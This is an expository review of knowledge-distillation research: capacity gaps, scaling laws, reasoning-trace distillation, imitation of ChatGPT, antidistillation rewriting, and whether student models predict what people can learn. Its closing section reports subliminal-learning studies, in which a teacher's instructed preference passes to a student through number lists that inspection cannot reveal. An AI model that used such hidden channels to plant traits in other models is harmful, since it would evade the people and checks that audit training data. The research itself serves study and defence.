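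Their remedy was a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, the two-layer student scored 70.16% without distillation, 72.57% when taught directly by the ten-layer teacher, and 73.51% when taught by a four-layer assistant. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the figures were 41.09%, 44.57% and 44.92%. An assistant with six layers would be midway between student and teacher in size, but the best one had four, which put its accuracy about midway between theirs.

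Cho and Hariharan had already tried distilling in steps and found that it didn't help. Going from a large network to a medium one and then to a small one gave an error of 8.04%, against 7.98% for going straight from large to small and 7.61% for starting with the medium network. The two groups also disagree about early stopping, since Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a six-layer teacher taught better the longer it had trained. That teacher may not have been strong enough to reach the point where further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. The gains from assistants are mostly under one percentage point, and Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the best test accuracy from 120 trials of each set-up, so it would be unwise to rely on any single comparison.

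### A scaling law for distillation

The most thorough account comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They measured each model by its loss, the average penalty for giving the actual next token too low a probability, so lower is better. Their formula for the student's loss $L_S$ is:

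$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens in its distillation data. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by training on that much text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

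The first term is the loss that a perfect copy of the teacher would have. The rest is the extra loss from imperfect copying, which shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more text, and grows as the teacher improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4 and the extra loss rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The student's loss falls from 2.60 to 2.55. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.3 and the extra loss rises to 0.27, the student's loss rises to 2.57. The student gets worse when the extra loss rises faster than the teacher's loss falls.

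The point at which a stronger teacher starts to produce a worse student depends on the ratio $L_T/\tilde L_S$, not on a fixed level of teacher ability. This ratio compares how well the teacher and student can each learn the same material, and the formula changes regime around the point where it equals $d_1$. A larger student, or one with more training text, has a lower $\tilde L_S$ and can therefore make use of a better teacher.

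The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are equal. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a gap in learning capacity rather than in size alone. Learning capacity covers both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them.

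They also proved that the gap appears in a much simpler setting, where the target is a sum of separate components. The teacher can use the first $m$ components and the student the first $n$. Each network also has a limit on its total strength, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. In an invented example, there are four components, each with a true coefficient of 1. The student can use only two of them, and both networks have a strength limit of 1.

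| Components the teacher uses | Teacher's coefficient on each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The teacher keeps improving as it uses more components, but it has to spread the same strength over all of them. Once it uses a third, it gets weaker on the two that the student can learn, and the student copies the weaker version. The student in the last row therefore learns the first two components less well than it did with a less capable teacher, even though it could represent them.

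Busbridge and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in small neural networks on an artificial puzzle. The input is a list of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and a pointer to one of them. If the number at the pointer is 0, the answer is the pointer's position, which is easy. Otherwise, the network has to find where else in the list the same number occurs. As the teacher got wider, a medium-sized student improved and then got worse. The same thing happened when only the teacher's training data increased. They found that the gap appears only when a task has both an easy part and a hard part.

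The law describes only students that learn from full probabilities on ordinary web text. Busbridge and colleagues expect it to extend to students trained on a teacher's written answers, but they can't be sure. They also found that with enough data or compute, ordinary training on the text always does at least as well as distillation. A student that learns little from a teacher may therefore be able to learn the same thing another way.

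### Reasoning traces that small models can't use

A gap of this kind for reasoning traces would be more relevant to human understanding, since people can read them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on worked solutions to 7,500 competition maths problems. They compared training on long traces, with a lot of checking and reconsidering, with training on short ones. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with solutions from one with 3 billion. The figures below are differences, in points, in the student's average score on five maths benchmarks. A negative number means the student did better with the short traces or the small teacher.

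| Student (parameters) | Long rather than short traces | Large rather than small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.6 | +1.6 |
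| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with long traces, and every larger one did better. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. Only the three smallest students did worse with the large teacher, one of them by less than a point.

Prior training also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that already specialised in maths lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size, and gained more from the large teacher. Models that already had instruction tuning (training to follow requests) showed a smaller gap than models that didn't. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly lack background knowledge. The tokens whose rankings changed most after training on the long or large-teacher traces were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

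Training on a mixture of data worked better than training on either kind alone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 40.3 points when trained on long traces and 43.4 on short ones, but 45.9 on a mixture with one long trace for every four short ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 when the student learned from only one of them. Adding some long traces to the short ones improved the student, though someone who tested only the long traces would have concluded that they were beyond it.

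### How much of the effect survives

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran the Qwen experiments with the original code and data, and also reported the students' scores from before distillation. The students were already good at maths, and training on another model's solutions made most of them worse. So Li and colleagues' figures largely show which kind of data harmed the students less, rather than which taught them more.

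The original experiments also kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. This isolates the effect of the teachers' reasoning style, but it removes a strong teacher's main practical advantage, which is solving more problems and so supplying more training examples.

For a second test, Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. They trained the students on all of each teacher's correct answers, and used only students smaller than their teachers. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students.

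In the comparison of large and small teachers, distillation consistently improved the students on 11 tasks, and eight of these showed a capacity gap. In the comparison of long and short traces, distillation consistently improved the students on ten tasks, and only two of these showed a gap. The effect of teacher size therefore remains on many of the tasks where distillation helps, while the harm from long traces mostly disappears. Even the eight gaps are uncertain, because most results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four representative tasks with three random seeds, none showed a reliable capacity gap.

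When the two teachers differed a lot in accuracy, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better. On the two clearest tasks, this advantage mostly disappeared when both teachers were limited to the same problems. The stronger teacher had been supplying 1.3 to 1.8 times as many examples on those tasks, and its reasoning doesn't seem to have been much better to learn from. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that one earlier remedy for the gap had appeared to work largely because its settings updated the student's weights fewer times. Gains like those from mixing traces need to be checked for the same problem.

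### The route can matter more than the student's size

A student may fail because it is too small to represent the solution, or because training never finds a solution it could represent. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing two ways of training the student. In ordinary distillation, the student learns only from the finished teacher, while in progressive distillation it learns from a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the teacher saved at intervals during its training.

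Their main test was the parity problem from the previous section, with 100 switches, six of which matter. The teacher had a hidden layer of 50,000 units and the student one of 100. For almost ten million training steps the teacher made no visible progress, and then its accuracy rose sharply. Panigrahi and colleagues took checkpoints from the start, middle and end of this rise, and used each to teach a student for a million steps before switching to the finished teacher. Only the student taught by the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

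At that moment the teacher had learned which six switches matter but still made mistakes, and its answers were correlated with the position of each one. The true answers aren't correlated with any single switch. The half-trained teacher's mistakes therefore revealed which switches to look at. The finished teacher made almost no mistakes, so its answers no longer contained this information. Soft targets can't explain the result, because Panigrahi and colleagues set the teacher's temperature so low that the student saw almost plain labels.

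They also proved a version of this for a simplified training procedure, with $d$ switches of which $k$ matter. Finding the relevant switches from the labels alone takes on the order of $d^{\,k-1}$ examples, or about ten billion for $d=100$ and $k=6$, ignoring constants. With the right checkpoint, the number of examples needed for this step grows only with $k^2$ and the logarithm of the student's size. In the experiments, the small student was already big enough to learn the task, and progressive distillation let it learn as fast as a much larger network.

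The effect extends beyond parity to language. Panigrahi and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar. The most useful checkpoint for teaching the student came when the teacher relied most heavily on the few words next to the gap, before it had learned to use longer contexts. Progressive distillation also improved a small language model trained on Wikipedia and books.

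In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sort the training problems from easy to hard and use weaker teachers for the easy ones and stronger teachers for the hard ones. They report that this works better than only sorting the problems or only moving from weaker to stronger teachers.

A smaller experiment of theirs shows why the match might matter. They trained a student with half a billion parameters on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of a set of school maths problems, then gave it the full test.

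| Teacher (parameters) | Student's accuracy after easy problems | Student's accuracy after hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| 7 billion | 43.2% | 42.4% |

The middle teacher was best for easy problems and the largest was best for hard ones, but the margins are under a point, so this is only suggestive. On the hard problems, the student also assigned higher probability to the largest teacher's solutions than to the smaller teachers', which is somewhat at odds with the idea that strong teachers are harder to copy.

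### Copying the teacher and doing the task

Most of these experiments score the student on the task, although distillation trains it to match the teacher. The two can come apart. In the scaling-law experiments, some students ended up better than their teachers at predicting text. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, studied the opposite case with a mathematical model of three networks: one that defines the correct answers $t_0$, a teacher $t$ that leaves out one factor, and a student $s$ that learns only from the teacher. They compare two errors, averaged over inputs:

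$$E_{ts}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big], \qquad E_{t_0s}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big]$$

The copying error measures how badly the student copies the teacher, and the task error measures how badly it does the task. Hara and Hino proved that making the missing factor more important has no effect on the copying error but steadily increases the task error. Engineers who measured only the copying error would therefore not notice that the student was getting worse at the task.

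If the copying error and the task error are both high, the student may be too small. If only the task error is high, a bigger student won't help, because the teacher is missing something. This result concerns idealised networks, but anyone comparing students with people needs the same distinction. If a chess program misjudges a certain kind of endgame, a student that copies the mistake will score higher on agreement with the program than a grandmaster who plays the endgame correctly. The grandmaster would score higher on a test of who wins the endgame. A fair comparison has to give both the same test, chosen according to whether the aim is to understand the program or to play good chess.

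### What this means for the proxy

Distillability depends on the teacher, the student's size and prior knowledge, the training settings, and the form and order of the lessons, as well as on the knowledge itself. Two more results show that the match between teacher and student can be improved from either side. *Warmup-Distill* (2025) describes a preparatory stage that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's before distillation. Larger Qwen teachers reliably produced better students on maths problems only with this stage. In *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the teacher, an image classifier, to relate categories the way its student did, and then distilled it again. This improved students by between 1.4 and 4.2 percentage points on average over ordinary distillation.

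A failed distillation is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is hard, even for that student. Trying several teachers and formats, and counting a concept as a failure only if all of them fail, would find more of what people can learn. But it would also make each success less informative, unless the extra teachers and formats happen to be ones that would also help people. In the invented example from the first section, people could learn 40 of the 100 concepts that the student passed and 10 of the 100 that it failed. Suppose that with more attempts the student passes half of the failed concepts that people can learn and half of those they can't. The student now passes 150 concepts, and people can learn 45 of them, so the share of passes that people can learn falls from 40% to 30%.

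It is safer to fix the teacher, the student and the format before looking at any human results, and to check that the conclusions hold for a second teacher-student pair. If the ranking of concepts changes completely with a different teacher or a slightly larger student, we are unlikely to learn much about people from it.

### Professors and primary school children

Engineers often explain the capacity gap by comparing it to human teaching. *Inplace knowledge distillation with teacher assistant for improved training* (2021) gives the usual version, in which a university professor may not be the ideal person to teach primary school children but can teach a schoolteacher, who then teaches the children. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a finding about children.

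The comparison between small models and people is partly reasonable. People also learn better when they have the background, which fits the result for the student model that specialised in maths. Beginners usually need simple cases before hard ones, and a short worked solution may well help them more than a long one with many revisions. If small models and people fail for these reasons, a student model's failures might show where people need more preparation.

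The mechanisms behind the gap are less familiar. In the example with four components, the better teacher is worse at the basics because it has spread a fixed strength over more components, whereas a mathematics professor doesn't get worse at arithmetic by learning topology. A professor can also notice that a child is lost and explain the point differently, but the teacher in ordinary distillation produces the same outputs for every student.

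The parity experiment differs even more from a classroom. The student there was helped by a statistical pattern in a half-trained network's mistakes, spread over a million examples. No one would teach a child that way, and a child who was told which six switches matter wouldn't need it. A direct test of the analogy would randomly assign people to study solutions from weaker or stronger models, then give them new problems to solve without help. If people who studied the strongest model's solutions did worse than those who studied a middling model's, and small models trained on the same solutions showed the same reversal, the capacity gap would be evidence for the proxy claim. At present, it is mainly a reason to be careful when interpreting a student model's failure.

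## Transfer that fails for reasons other than complexity

A student model can fail even when it is big enough for the task and has a suitable teacher. Its training may settle on a poor solution, its training data may leave out most of what the test covers, or someone may have altered the teacher's text to make it bad for training. People learning the same thing don't necessarily face these obstacles, so each can produce false negatives, where distillation fails on something people could understand.

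### Identical networks that disagree

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how closely students copy their teachers. They called this fidelity, and their simplest measure of it is the share of $n$ test inputs on which the student's top answer $\hat y_s$ is the same as the teacher's, $\hat y_t$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_t(x_i) = \hat y_s(x_i)\}$$

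The most informative case is self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher. The student could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights, so its size can't explain a failure to do so.

They first tried this on handwritten digits with LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They trained the teacher on only 200 digits, which left it about 85% accurate, and then trained the student on the teacher's outputs for a much larger set of images. With enough images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of the test, so it had also learned nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

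The same procedure fell far short of that with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where teacher and student agreed on only about 70% to 75% of test images, even with up to 50,000 artificial images added to the training data. The extra images improved agreement somewhat but lowered the student's accuracy. With fewer images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. When the teacher was the average of three networks' predictions, closer copying was associated with slightly better accuracy, but a large gap in agreement remained.

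Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Larger students copied the three-network teacher hardly any better. Fidelity was also low with another network design, with ImageNet photographs and with film reviews. The remaining explanations were that the training images might not determine how the teacher behaves on other images, or that the training algorithm might fail to match the teacher even on the training images.

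The evidence suggested that the training algorithm was largely responsible for the failure. When the training images were heavily altered or artificial, the student often disagreed with the teacher on those same images. Training for longer or with a different algorithm didn't help much. But a student whose starting weights were close to the teacher's reached nearly 100% agreement. The teacher's knowledge was equally complex wherever the student started, so complexity can't explain the difference in agreement.

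Two models can agree simply because both are right, so agreement does not by itself show that one has copied the other. Suppose three models are trained separately and are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of inputs. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither is a copy of it. To check for this effect, Stanton and colleagues distilled another student in the same way from a separately trained teacher and tested whether it agreed with the original teacher just as often. Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs to keep people from matching a model's answers simply by being right.

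Later work slightly softens this conclusion. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that in self-distillation with small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* finds that distillation can indirectly pass on properties such as how the teacher locates objects and which misleading images fool it. *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* identifies two other training methods that are likely to improve fidelity, but the transfer is still imperfect.

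Some of the resemblance between teacher and student may also predate distillation. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) ranked the sentences in maths reasoning traces by how strongly later parts of the trace drew on them inside each model. The correlation between the teacher's and student's rankings was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after.

### Style without ability

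In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open language models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to about 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

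About 70 crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On targeted tests, however, the students did no better than before imitation, and sometimes worse. These tests included exam questions from many subjects, factual questions about Wikipedia topics, and programming problems. Training on more conversations of the same kind didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but little of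 its knowledge, and that raters without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors.

The missing knowledge was often simple. A person can learn a fact about a Wikipedia topic from one sentence, but a student model is unlikely to learn it from conversations that never mention it. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained a student model on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, it improved a lot and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. So the earlier failure was largely due to what the training data covered. Using that failure to decide which of ChatGPT's knowledge people could learn would have wrongly ruled out many simple facts.

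The ratings are no better as evidence about people, because the crowd workers only said which reply they preferred. They preferred, or at least didn't mind, a lot of false information.

Distillation has improved a lot since then, mainly because students now start from stronger models and train on worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter student trained on about 17,000 reasoning traces solved 54% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition. A 7-billion-parameter student solved 33% after the same training and 47% after training on 114,000 traces, so more data did help this time.

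These figures don't show how much the students could do beforehand. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from before and after distillation for a smaller student. Llama-3.2-3B solved 43.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, before distillation and 57.5% after it, averaged over three runs. This is a real gain in ability on a targeted test, which the 2023 students didn't show, and it fits the earlier finding that imitation works much better on a narrow task.

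*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines distillation for medical diagnosis, where the students' answers improved but their written reasoning got worse. The reasoning was considerably noisier even when the final answer was correct. This is roughly the reverse of the 2023 result, where the text looked right but the content was wrong. A researcher who scores only a student's answers could therefore record a success even though the reasoning had become harder for people to follow or check.

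### Text altered to prevent copying

Companies that sell reasoning models often hide the models' reasoning traces or show only summaries, partly to stop competitors from training student models on them. Some researchers are looking for a less drastic protection, called antidistillation. They alter the traces so that a student learns little from them but customers can still read them. If this works, it deliberately produces false negatives, because the student fails to learn from traces that people can understand. The student's failure is a correct prediction only if the alterations confuse people too.

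*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes. The teacher could still get 70% of answers right, while students trained on its traces did worse than before distillation. Simply making the teacher's word choice more random had the same effect on students only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

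Readers probably wouldn't learn much from these traces either. Hartman and colleagues found nonsensical words and long repetitions in them, and classed about 59% of the average trace as meaningless. Dao and colleagues found traces that switched language partway through. So this is at best weak evidence of a difference between student models and people.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to rewrite each finished trace while keeping the answer correct. The table gives the students' accuracy on GSM8K after training on the original traces, the rewritten traces, or the final answers alone.

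| Student (parameters) | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The rewritten traces were barely more useful for training than no traces at all. Lower accuracy wasn't the cause, because the rewriting model fixed some of the teacher's errors and raised answer accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6%.

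Dao and colleagues measured a score of 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter student before distillation. We can compare these scores with that baseline because, although the two tests differ in some details, both used the same teacher and the scores after training on ordinary traces are nearly identical. At 8.6%, the student had lost most of the ability it already had, whereas a person who reads a confusing explanation doesn't usually forget how to do school maths.

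The last column is stronger evidence for the same point. Training on bare answers gave the worst scores, even though an answer such as "42" is easy to read. Presumably the student models learned to answer without working anything out. Very low scores after distillation therefore don't show that the training text was hard to understand.

Ma and colleagues also report that stronger students lose more points, which would be odd if the rewritten text were simply too difficult for small models. But the stronger students started with higher scores, and all three students lost between 80% and 85% of their original score. It isn't clear why the rewritten traces were so damaging. Their wording was dense and technical, but when the teacher was told to write in that style from the start, its students stayed within 3% of the ordinary result. The style alone may do little harm, or the teacher may have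 largely failed to follow the instruction.

No people judged whether the rewritten traces were readable. Ma and colleagues instead asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to score 150 traces from a different maths collection. It rated their readability at 3.73 out of 5, slightly below the 3.96 it gave the originals. However, the most effective rewriting instruction had explicitly asked for text that would be unclear to non-specialists. If the rewriting model followed that instruction, many ordinary readers would struggle with the traces too, and the traces could be false negatives only for experts. Relying on a language model's scores also assumes that models are good judges of what people can read, which is close to the question at issue.

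Other antidistillation studies have the same weakness:

- *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that its altered traces lost at most 6.2% in naturalness, compared with 27.2% to 46.8% for Savani and colleagues' method. The judge was ChatGPT-5.5-Instant.
- Hartman and colleagues delete influential sentences, starting with those about planning and checking, and say that the traces remain legible to users. They too relied on a model's ratings. On GSM8K, its overall score fell from 4.89 to 4.68 when they deleted up to five sentences per trace, and to 1.06 when they deleted up to 30.
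- Dao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate fluency. They also inspected 100 traces by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one, but they were checking whether the reasoning was correct and complete. They didn't test how easily other people could follow it.

In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the most readable altered traces did little to keep the student model from learning. At the mildest setting, the traces scored 97.5 out of 100 for fluency, and the student reached 56.1% accuracy, against 57.5% with ordinary traces. At the strongest setting, the student's accuracy fell to 39.2%, but fluency fell to 79.3 and the teacher's own accuracy dropped by about 21 percentage points.

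Ding and colleagues have the best evidence of a real false negative, and they also asked people. They removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from the traces, and moved each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that led to it. Most of the text stayed the same. They found a close match in the new version for 91% of the pieces of the original, compared with 18% for a version made of summaries. The table shows the students' average scores on four tests of maths, programming and science.

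| Student (parameters) | Original traces | Reordered traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 69.8 | 63.7 |

Every student did worse with the reordered traces, and the 14-billion-parameter student lost the most. Extra data didn't make up for the change. The 7-billion-parameter maths student scored 43.6 after training on 114,000 reordered traces, less than it scored with 17,000 original ones.

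Ding and colleagues attribute this to the difference between reading an argument and producing one. Mathematicians often state a result before proving it, and a student model trained on such text learns to write in the same order. On a new problem, it states the conclusion before doing the working, and often gets it wrong. Human readers have no trouble with that order, because they can take in the content without having to solve the next problem the same way.

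The human evaluation consisted of 31 questionnaires, each with four pairs of traces. Half of the 124 comparisons were between original and reordered traces, and most participants found the two about equally informative. They clearly preferred the reordered traces to summaries. Participants only judged how informative the traces seemed, and didn't have to find an error or solve a new problem. Still, the original and reordered traces are so similar that it would be surprising if people understood one much better than the other. The student models' failure was only partial, though, as the largest kept 91% of its score.

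## What students learn from signals that people cannot read

False positives are the bigger danger for anyone who treats a student's success as a sign that people could learn the same thing. Researchers have found several cases where a student learns from material that means little or nothing to a person. The mildest involves the soft targets used in standard distillation, and the strangest involves lists of random-looking numbers.

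### A digit the student had never seen

In one experiment on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still received the teacher's probabilities for all ten digits, so each image of a 2 or an 8 came with the teacher's probability that it was a 3.

The student made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the examples of a digit it had never seen. Most of its errors on threes occurred because its bias for 3, a constant added to the score for that digit, was much too low. When Hinton and colleagues raised the bias by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so the student now got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test images, so these figures slightly overstate the student's performance. In a harder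 version, the student saw only 7s and 8s. After a similar correction, it classified all ten digits with an error rate of 13.2%.

The information is in the ratios between very small probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher considers one image of a 2 a thousand times more likely to be a 3 than a 7 ($10^{-6}$ against $10^{-9}$), while for another 2 the two figures may be the other way round. At a temperature of 20, the first image is half as likely to be a 3 as a 2, and about a third as likely to be a 7 as a 2, so the student can learn from the difference.

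A person can read part of this signal, but "this 2 looks like a 3" is clear only to someone who already knows what a 3 looks like. The student had to work out the shape from tens of thousands of scores for how closely images resembled a 3. A patient person might be able to do something similar with a few well-chosen images and a hint about which parts to compare, but no one could do it from the full table of probabilities.

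### Why soft targets help

The experiment with the missing 3 shows that soft targets contain information about which answers resemble each other, but this information may not be why they help in ordinary distillation, where the student sees every category. There are two other possible explanations.

One explanation is that the teacher's confidence affects how much the student learns from each example. If a teacher gives "dog" a probability of 99% for a clear picture and 60% for a blurry one, the clear picture has more influence on the student. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) describes two tests of this idea. In the first, students learned from plain labels, but each image counted in proportion to the teacher's highest probability for it. In the second, students received the teacher's highest probability unchanged and the rest in shuffled order, so that the number meant for "cat" might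 go to "car". Students still gained something from both treatments, so resemblance between categories can't be the whole explanation.

The other explanation is regularisation, which is anything that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Label smoothing is a simple form of it. The engineer lowers the correct answer's target from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the wrong answers. These targets are soft but contain no information about which categories resemble each other. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2020) hand-designed a teacher that was always right and rated all wrong answers equally. It improved students about as much as a real teacher did. But Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that teachers trained with label smoothing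 produced worse students, even when the teachers were more accurate. Smoothing had erased much of the information about resemblance between categories, and this loss seems to have hurt the students.

All three explanations are probably partly right. For the proxy claim, this means a student's improvement from soft targets doesn't measure how much it has learned from the teacher. Some of the improvement may come from regularisation, which fixes a problem with training networks and has no obvious counterpart in human teaching.

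The part of the signal that shows which classes resemble each other is the easiest to show people. *Interpreting Deep Classifier by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (2018) describes a tool that plots each full set of probabilities as a point on a simple map. Suppose a classifier gives one picture 60% for cat and 40% for dog, and another 60% for cat and 40% for airplane. Both predictions have the same entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. But confusing a cat with a dog makes more sense than confusing it with an airplane, so a person should trust the second prediction less, and the map can show that it is unusual.

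Information about which categories resemble each other may also make the student easier to interpret. *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (2023) counts "concept detectors", units inside a network that respond to something people have a name for, such as an object or texture. Distilled students had more of them, which the paper attributes to information from the teacher about similar categories. This is mildly encouraging, but a student could have more concept detectors and still make its decisions in a way nobody can follow.

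### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Soft targets are at least about the task, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers in the requested format. They then trained a second copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often named the owl. They found similar effects when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces.

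Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a teacher instructed to love cats. They trained the student on up to 10,000 lists of numbers and collected 2,000 answers about its favourite animal. The student named the cat in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A control student, trained on lists from a teacher without that instruction, named the cat in 2.9%, so training on numbers wasn't enough by itself to produce the preference.

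Nobody has found a way to detect the preference by reading the numbers. Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to look for it, and also put the lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, but neither method revealed it. The lists strongly affect a model trained on them but apparently not one that only reads them in its prompt, and people can only read them.

The data might still carry a meaning too subtle for these checks to detect. For instance, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before copying it into both teacher and student. If the effect depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and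 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections matter a lot, though Hadley and Gultepe don't consider it proof that such connections are the only cause.

In some models the signal is simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models. At least for Pythia, a person could therefore distinguish a biased teacher's lists from an unbiased one's by counting first numbers, but could not tell from the counts that the bias was toward cats or elephants.

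Anyone can understand a fondness for cats, but people cannot read it in the examples that taught it to the student. The student's success correctly predicts that people could understand what it learned, but for the wrong reason. It is a false positive for whether people could learn the same thing from the same examples, which is what researchers need to know when they use a student to choose teaching examples for people.

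### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why.

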